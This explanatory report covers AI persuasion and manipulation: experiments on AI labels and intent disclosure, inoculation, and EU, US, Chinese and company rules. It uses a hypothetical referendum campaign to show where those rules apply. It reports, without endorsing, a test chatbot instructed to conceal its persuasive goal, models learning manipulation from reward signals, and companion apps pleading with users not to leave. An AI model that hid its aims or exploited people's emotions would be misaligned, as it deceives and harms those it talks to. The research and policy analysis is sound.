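Early studies disagreed about whether labelling a message as AI-written lowers people's ratings of it. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes one study in which people disliked vaccine messages more when told that an AI had written them, and another in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written. In a further study, messages matched to the reader's personality got similar ratings with and without the label. All these results concern ratings of the messages, not changes of opinion.

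In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes, and measured how much their support changed. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Support rose by 9.74 points on average. Messages with the AI label moved people 0.11 points more than unlabelled ones (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). At the lower end of that interval, the label would have reduced the effect by about a sixth.

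Older participants were an exception, since the AI label reduced persuasion among them by about 3 points compared with the human label. The AI label described the AI as an expert, which may have made it more reassuring than a plain AI label.

More importantly, the messages relied on evidence and expert opinion. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that readers judge such arguments on their content, and that an AI label might weaken personal, human-sounding or tailored messages more. For example, a letter that begins "my grandmother lost her home in the last flood" could become much less persuasive if readers learn that a model wrote it.

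### Disclosing the intent to persuade

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared an AI label with a fuller disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, using Hackenburg and colleagues' information strategy. The researchers told all participants that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy. One group saw no further disclosure, another saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat, and the third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and a directive to conceal its persuasive goal.

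| Disclosure | Participants | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 |
| AI label, intent and instructions | 497 | 6.3 |

The label made practically no difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Disclosing the intent and instructions reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who saw this disclosure argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier. They also didn't leave sooner, and wrote slightly more messages than the control group. The effect didn't detectably depend on whether people had supported the policy beforehand.

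Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label failed because participants already knew they had talked to an AI. Between 98% and 99% of each group knew this, including the group without a label. But this explanation doesn't work for the earlier result on written messages, where only 31% of people who saw no label thought an AI was the author. The two results make more sense together if people care less about who is making a factual argument than about what that person or AI wants from them.

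The reduction of 6.8 points may not carry over to a milder notice. Participants read that the chatbot had orders to hide its goal, which would make most people suspicious of anything it said. Because the experiment tested the disclosure only as a whole, it doesn't show how much of the reduction a simple statement such as "this chatbot will try to persuade you" would produce. An honest campaign would have no concealment to disclose, so its notice might reduce its persuasiveness less. The researchers also chose issues on which AI had been especially persuasive. They note that people may get used to such notices, or that senders may write misleading ones.

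The experiment also didn't measure whether people became better at separating true claims from false ones, so the smaller shift doesn't show that their judgement improved. If the disclosure halved the influence of both kinds of claim, it left people less persuaded but no better informed. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about political bias had this drawback, since it made a chatbot less effective at correcting economic misconceptions.

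### How people judge AI outreach before it starts

Outside an experiment, people can refuse to talk to a campaign's chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to name an issue that mattered to them, then described outreach from a campaign on the other side. They randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether it used a human or an AI chatbot. The table shows how each feature changed answers on seven-point scales. Asterisks mark significant effects.

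| Judgement | Persuading instead of informing, US / UK | AI instead of a human, US / UK |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to one's freedom | +0.87* / +0.79* | +0.19* / +0.27* |
| Acceptability | −0.50* / −0.57* | −0.58* / −0.55* |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38* / +0.40* | +0.55* / +0.48* |
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 / −0.23* | +0.02 / −0.03 |

People saw persuasion mainly as a threat to their freedom, while they objected to AI more because they felt campaigns shouldn't operate this way. Combining AI and persuasion didn't provoke the especially strong reaction the researchers had expected. In the UK, the penalties for AI and for persuasion partly overlapped on several measures.

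Using AI made people think worse of a campaign in the earlier study, but the AI label in the live experiment did not. The comparisons differed, because participants in the earlier study judged AI against a human campaigner, while everyone in the live experiment knew they were talking to a machine. In the live experiment, disclosing intent made people rate the campaign's methods as less acceptable and favour stronger penalties for it. The council could therefore lose goodwill by using a chatbot even if residents are just as willing to talk to it, and lose more if they discover that it was hiding its purpose.

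### Warnings and training

Experiments suggest that recognising tailored messages is easier than resisting them. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021) had people complete a short personality questionnaire before judging whether advertisements were aimed at them. This improved their accuracy by up to 26 percentage points in two experiments with 828 participants in total. Carrella and colleagues then tested warnings shown alongside political advertisements tailored to the reader's personality, and found that the warnings didn't eliminate the tailored advertisements' advantage. Like Klenk's marketing expert, people may know that an advertisement targets them and still respond to it.

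Training people to spot emotional manipulation has a similar gap. Inoculation, or "prebunking", shows people weakened examples of a technique so that they can recognise it later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment that used YouTube ads to show about 5.4 million users 90-second videos on techniques such as emotional language and scapegoating, so the method can reach large audiences.

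It is less clear whether inoculation improves judgement. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 7,286 participants in which inoculation helped people identify emotional manipulation, but helped them tell true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy. It also cites a more favourable meta-analysis of 33 experiments, in which inoculation against misinformation improved people's discernment without making them distrust everything. Most of this research used fixed content such as posts and videos, whereas in a conversation helpful and manipulative replies can alternate, and people have to respond as they go.

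*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports early evidence from two preregistered studies that a brief lesson offers some protection in conversations with AI. The timing of a warning may matter as well as its content, since *AI Watchdog* cites brain-imaging research in which people ignored warnings more often when these interrupted another task. If the council wants residents to take in a notice about its chatbot's purpose, it should probably show it before the conversation starts, not while they are writing a reply.

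## Laws and company rules

The European Union has the most detailed rules on persuasion by AI. It bans some harmful manipulation, requires companies to disclose certain uses of AI, and limits the personal data that political advertisers can use. American law mostly targets deception, while China regulates chatbots that form emotional relationships with their users. AI companies have their own rules, which sometimes restrict political campaigns more than the law does.

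### The EU ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has prohibited harmful manipulation since February 2025. The ban applies only if all of the following are true:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
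4. That decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains how the European Commission interprets each condition. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, according to *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

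Subliminal techniques work outside awareness, for example by flashing an image too quickly to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Purposefully manipulative techniques undermine a person's free choice, typically by exploiting biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances. The guidelines' examples include a system that uses personal data to write highly persuasive messages, if the messages influence people enough to cause significant harm.

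The ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The guidelines cover systems that learn to manipulate from their training data or from human feedback, so a company can't defend itself by saying the technique came from its reward model. They also cover open manipulation that people notice but can't resist, which brings the ban closer to Klenk's account of manipulation than to the view that manipulation has to be hidden. Accidental falsehoods usually fall outside the ban if the provider has warned users about them and built in safeguards.

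Material distortion means more than a minor influence. Authorities normally consider how the technique would affect an average member of the targeted group, an approach the Commission borrows from consumer law. When messages are highly personalised, authorities can consider the particular person instead. This matters for tailoring because a message that wouldn't persuade most people might persuade the person it was written for.

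Most experiments on AI persuasion couldn't show material distortion. A chatbot that moves someone's opinion by ten points with sound arguments has changed their mind without impairing their judgement. An authority would need evidence of impaired judgement, such as Chen and colleagues' finding that readers became worse at identifying fallacies when a model added emotion.

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether it is significant depends on factors such as how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. Political harm is harder to fit into these categories. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, points out in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that profiling voters could affect them significantly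 without causing significant harm under the Act.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Authorities don't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, but they must show material distortion of behaviour and significant harm that occurred or was reasonably likely. The Commission's examples include scams aimed at older people and predatory loan advertisements aimed at poor neighbourhoods. Loneliness isn't a covered vulnerability, because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may still break the first ban.

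The guidelines allow persuasion that appeals to emotions as well as reason if it is transparent and accurate and respects people's freedom to choose. Personalised advertising is "not inherently manipulative", according to a passage quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. But the Commission treats it as manipulation if an advertiser secretly infers consumers' emotions to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

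A company that violates the European Union's two bans on AI manipulation can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission argues that because the penalties are so severe, the bans should be read narrowly. The July 2026 amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, left both bans unchanged. It made the EU's AI Office solely responsible for supervising most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include the major chatbots.

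### Duties to disclose AI

The four disclosure duties in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. The omnibus postponed other parts of the Act but gave extra time for only one of these duties, the marking of generated content. Systems that were on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to comply with it.

| Situation | Who is responsible | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
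| A person interacts with an AI system | Provider | Make sure the person knows it is AI, unless that is obvious |
| A system generates text, images, audio or video | Provider | Mark the output in a form that software can detect |
| A system recognises emotions from biometric data | Organisation using it | Inform the people exposed to it |
| An organisation publishes a deepfake, or AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Organisation using it | Disclose that AI generated or altered it |

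The marks on generated text can be watermarks, metadata or other signals. They are meant for software, so a reader may never see them. Metadata is lost when the text is printed, as in a letter from a council. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Commission's guidelines allow a single technique if it is good enough, while the accompanying code of practice requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark.

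The duty to label public-interest text doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A campaign can therefore avoid the label by having an employee check and approve its messages.

The emotion-recognition duty covers a chatbot that reads a person's heart rate, like the one Wei and colleagues tested, but not one that infers fear from what someone writes, because written words aren't biometric data. More importantly, Article 50 doesn't require a sender to disclose that a message is tailored or that a chatbot is trying to persuade. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing the chatbot's intent and instructions reduced persuasion, but an AI label alone had no measurable effect.

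### Personal data in political advertising

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) regulates the data used to tailor messages. According to Osborne Clarke (2024), most of it applies from 10 October 2025. It covers advertising about elections and referendums, including local ones, and about proposed laws.

The regulation lets online political advertisers use personal data to target people only under three conditions. The organisation controlling the data must have collected it from the people themselves. Those people must have given explicit consent to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent. And the advertiser can't build profiles from sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion, ethnicity or health. The regulation also bans targeting anyone known to be at least a year below voting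 age.

Advertisers must disclose which groups they targeted, what kinds of data they used and whether they used AI to target or deliver the advertisement. These provisions don't require them to disclose that AI wrote it. The regulation doesn't govern the content of political advertisements, so it doesn't limit appeals to fear or anger.

Organisations can send newsletters to their own members and subscribers without meeting these conditions, but only if they don't use personal data to further select recipients or messages. A party could send all its subscribers the same frightening email, but it couldn't use this exemption to send anxious subscribers a special version.

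The rules have affected platforms more than the text alone suggests. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU in 2025, citing the regulation. This removed generic advertisements as well as tailored ones, and may have encouraged campaigns to use direct messages and unpaid posts instead.

Annex III of the AI Act classifies systems intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote as high-risk. It exempts tools whose output doesn't reach voters directly, such as software for scheduling canvassers. High-risk systems must have risk management, documentation and human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026).

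### Harmful manipulation in the code of practice

The AI Act also requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the European Commission describes as voluntary.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; and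 loss of control over AI.

Developers have to estimate how likely and how severe the risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and add safeguards until it is. This is the only one of the EU rules that directly addresses a model's ability to persuade, whether or not anyone has misused it. Its weakness is that developers set much of the standard for acceptable risk themselves.

### One campaign under all the EU rules

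Suppose a town in the EU is holding a referendum on a €40 levy for its river wall. A campaign group buys residents' web browsing records and uses them to infer who is high in neuroticism. It then has a model write frightening messages for those residents and runs them as online advertisements.

The group has already broken the political advertising regulation because it bought the data and has no explicit consent. It doesn't matter whether the messages are accurate or whether they worked.

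The case is harder to decide if residents complete the group's own personality quiz and consent to its use in political advertising. Personality isn't on the list of sensitive data, but a neuroticism score might reveal something about mental health. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal sensitive facts get the same protection, so the campaign would be taking a legal risk. It is also unclear whether a trait a model infers from someone's answers counts as data collected from that person.

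The bans in Article 5 probably don't apply. The hidden profiling counts against the campaign, because lawful persuasion is supposed to be transparent. But paying €40 a year for a wall is hardly significant harm, even for a resident who would have voted no in a calmer mood. If the messages falsely claimed that the wall was about to collapse and frightened people into selling their homes at a loss, the harm could be significant.

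| Rule | Where it would apply | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Political advertising regulation | Online targeting with bought data or without explicit consent | Printed letters, and frightening content as such |
| Manipulation ban, Article 5(1)(a) | Deceptive or manipulative messages likely to cause serious loss or distress | Messages unlikely to cause significant harm |
| Vulnerability ban, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting cognitive decline in older residents, if significant harm is likely | Neuroticism, which isn't a listed vulnerability |
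| Disclosure, Article 50 | A campaign chatbot that could pass for a person | Text that a person reviews and takes responsibility for |
| High-risk duties, Annex III | A system intended to influence the vote | Any use before December 2027 |
| Code of practice | The company that developed the model | The campaign itself |

The limits on online targeting don't apply if the group mails its frightening messages as printed letters. The EU's general data protection law still does, so the group needs a legal basis for the profiling and must treat residents' data fairly. If it obtains the data lawfully and its claims are accurate, it could probably send the letters to frightened people.

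### Deception, companions and free speech in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the main federal consumer law, prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Both tests apply to AI as they do to any other sales method.

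The law clearly covers a chatbot that invents a flood warning to sell insurance, but less clearly covers companion apps that plead with users not to leave. The most effective reply in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment kept people for about a minute and a half. That is hard to call a substantial injury, and they could have closed the app. A stronger case would involve children or months of compulsive use. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to young people and how they make money from engagement.

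States have passed more specific laws. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. Both require operators to have procedures for responding when users express suicidal thoughts and to give notice that the companion isn't human. In California, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. An earlier version of the California bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards designed to increase engagement, but legislators removed that provision. The final law therefore addresses some of the most serious outcomes of emotional attachment, but not most of the techniques that create it.

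Texas comes closer to regulating manipulation itself. Since January 2026, it has prohibited AI systems intended to encourage suicide, self-harm, violence or crime. The law requires intent and covers far fewer situations than the EU ban.

California's 2018 bot law makes it illegal to use a bot to influence a vote while intentionally misleading people about whether it is human. More than two dozen states also restrict deceptive AI-generated political content, especially fake depictions of candidates, or require labels on it. These laws don't affect a truthful message that a model has tailored to someone's fears.

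The First Amendment, which protects free speech, would make much stricter rules hard to defend. Governments can ban misleading commercial advertising, but courts protect political speech much more strongly. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court upheld the right to distribute anonymous leaflets about a local school levy. That ruling suggests that courts can strike down even disclosure rules when the speech is political.

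Limits on the use of data may also be unconstitutional in the United States. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions in their marketing unless the doctors consented. The companies used the records to tailor their sales pitches. If the Constitution protects tailoring by drug sellers, an American version of the EU's consent rule for political advertising would probably be open to the same challenge.

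State laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order couldn't repeal any law by itself. It also proposed national legislation that would override state AI rules but exempt child-safety laws, which gives rules on AI companions for young people a better chance of surviving than broader ones.

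### Emotional attachment in China

China regulates emotional interaction with AI more directly than either the EU or the United States. Five government departments issued rules on human-like AI services in April 2026, and these took effect on 15 July. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the risks that prompted the rules were emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users.

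The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that China's December 2025 draft rules could have covered only AI companions or almost every chatbot, depending on what counted as "emotional interaction". The final rules seem narrower. According to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), they cover services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication in continuous emotional interactions. That includes companion apps but probably not a chatbot that has one conversation about a levy.

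These services can't generate content for minors that could trigger extreme emotional responses, encourage unsafe behaviour or promote harmful habits. The rule doesn't require proof that the content was false, so it could cover a frightening but accurate message to a teenager. The EU bans would cover that message only if it was manipulative and likely to cause significant harm.

Another Chinese law, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, requires companies that use automated systems to send people information or marketing to offer a version that isn't based on their personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. Companies can therefore tailor messages until the user objects, whereas the EU's political advertising regulation requires them to get consent first.

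The Chinese rules also serve the state. National security is one of the rules' aims, the Cyberspace Administration of China says, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). Separate rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". An AI-generated argument can therefore be illegal because of its political position, even if it is calm, accurate and untailored, so these rules aren't a model for countries that want to protect independent judgement.

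### Company thresholds and usage policies

AI companies restrict persuasion in two ways. A safety framework commits a company to testing a model for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards if the model reaches a threshold. A usage policy sets out what customers can't do with the model.

| Company | Threshold for persuasion or manipulation | Rule on political use |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Added in September 2025 | Bans deceptive claims about democratic processes |
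| OpenAI | Dropped in April 2025 | Bans political campaigning and lobbying |
| Anthropic | None in its 2025 framework | Bans voter targeting and deceptive political uses |

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks. A model would reach the "high" level if it could change beliefs that ordinary human-written content wouldn't change, and the "critical" level if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium". One of OpenAI's tests compared models' arguments with human replies from r/changemyview, and several models scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles. But the test used graders' ratings and didn't measure whether opinions changed.

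In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It had limited the framework to severe harms, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and decided that persuasion didn't meet the criteria. It planned to address persuasion through usage rules, monitoring for misuse such as influence operations, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The Model Spec allows general political arguments but prohibits content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate their political views.

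A reasonable argument for this change is that the harm from persuasion is usually gradual and depends on who uses the model and for what, so monitoring use may reveal more than testing before release. But monitoring can find a campaign only after it has started, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to delaying a model that is too persuasive. The old "high" level also described something close to a 2026 finding that AI changed more opinions than elite debaters did. OpenAI has signed the EU code of practice, so it still has to assess harmful manipulation, even though its own framework no longer tracks that risk.

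Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold in September 2025 for models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe harm. Its researchers test for this by measuring both manipulative cues and changes in what people believe and do, as in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. In November 2025, the company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. Because the definition requires severe harm on a large scale, a model could be very persuasive and still fall below the threshold.

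The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for persuasion, and the company relies more on usage rules and on how it trains Claude to behave. In September 2025, it replaced a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with a narrower ban on deceptive or disruptive political uses and on voter targeting. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, permits emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, and rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. This standard resembles the Commission's idea of lawful persuasion, but it mainly governs how Claude itself tries to influence people. When someone asks Claude to write a persuasive essay, Claude makes a separate judgement about harm.

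OpenAI's policy would bar the river-wall campaign from using its models at all, while Anthropic's would allow a general letter but not one aimed at anxious voters. Neither company can enforce its rules on a campaign that runs an open model on its own computers. Even on their own services, the companies may not be able to tell that a request for "a letter to worried homeowners about flooding" comes from a political campaign.

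### Technique, data, disclosure or outcome

Rules about technique address manipulation regardless of what data the sender used. But officials have to decide when a frightening message becomes manipulative, and a broad rule could discourage people from giving vivid, truthful warnings. The EU reduced that risk by also requiring significant harm, but this requirement excludes most political persuasion. A ban on false claims would be easier to apply and could matter, because GPT-4o became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues instructed it to be accurate. In the United States, however, the First Amendment protects many false political statements.

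An authority can check compliance with data rules before any harm occurs, by asking whether people consented. These rules protect privacy and make it harder to single out anxious or grieving people, but they do much less to limit persuasion. Judging by Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a ban on profiles would leave about 95% of a chatbot's persuasive effect in place. People also reveal their concerns during a conversation, and a consent rule designed for advertising databases doesn't fit a chatbot that responds to what they wrote.

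Disclosure interferes least with what senders can say, and it lets people decide whether to listen. Current laws mostly require disclosure that the speaker is an AI, but the evidence suggests that the AI's purpose matters more. A rule could require campaign chatbots to state at the start who is paying for them and what they want the person to do. However, such a notice may also make people less willing to believe accurate information, so public health agencies would have reason to object.

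Outcome rules restrict senders only after someone is harmed. They work reasonably well for fraud, where investigators can trace a payment to a particular lie, but badly for elections, because nobody can identify which voters a message influenced. Regulators could require the largest senders to withhold their messages from a small random group and report how its opinions or votes differed from those of people who received them. This would measure a campaign's effect, but officials would need a separate test of whether it had persuaded people fairly.
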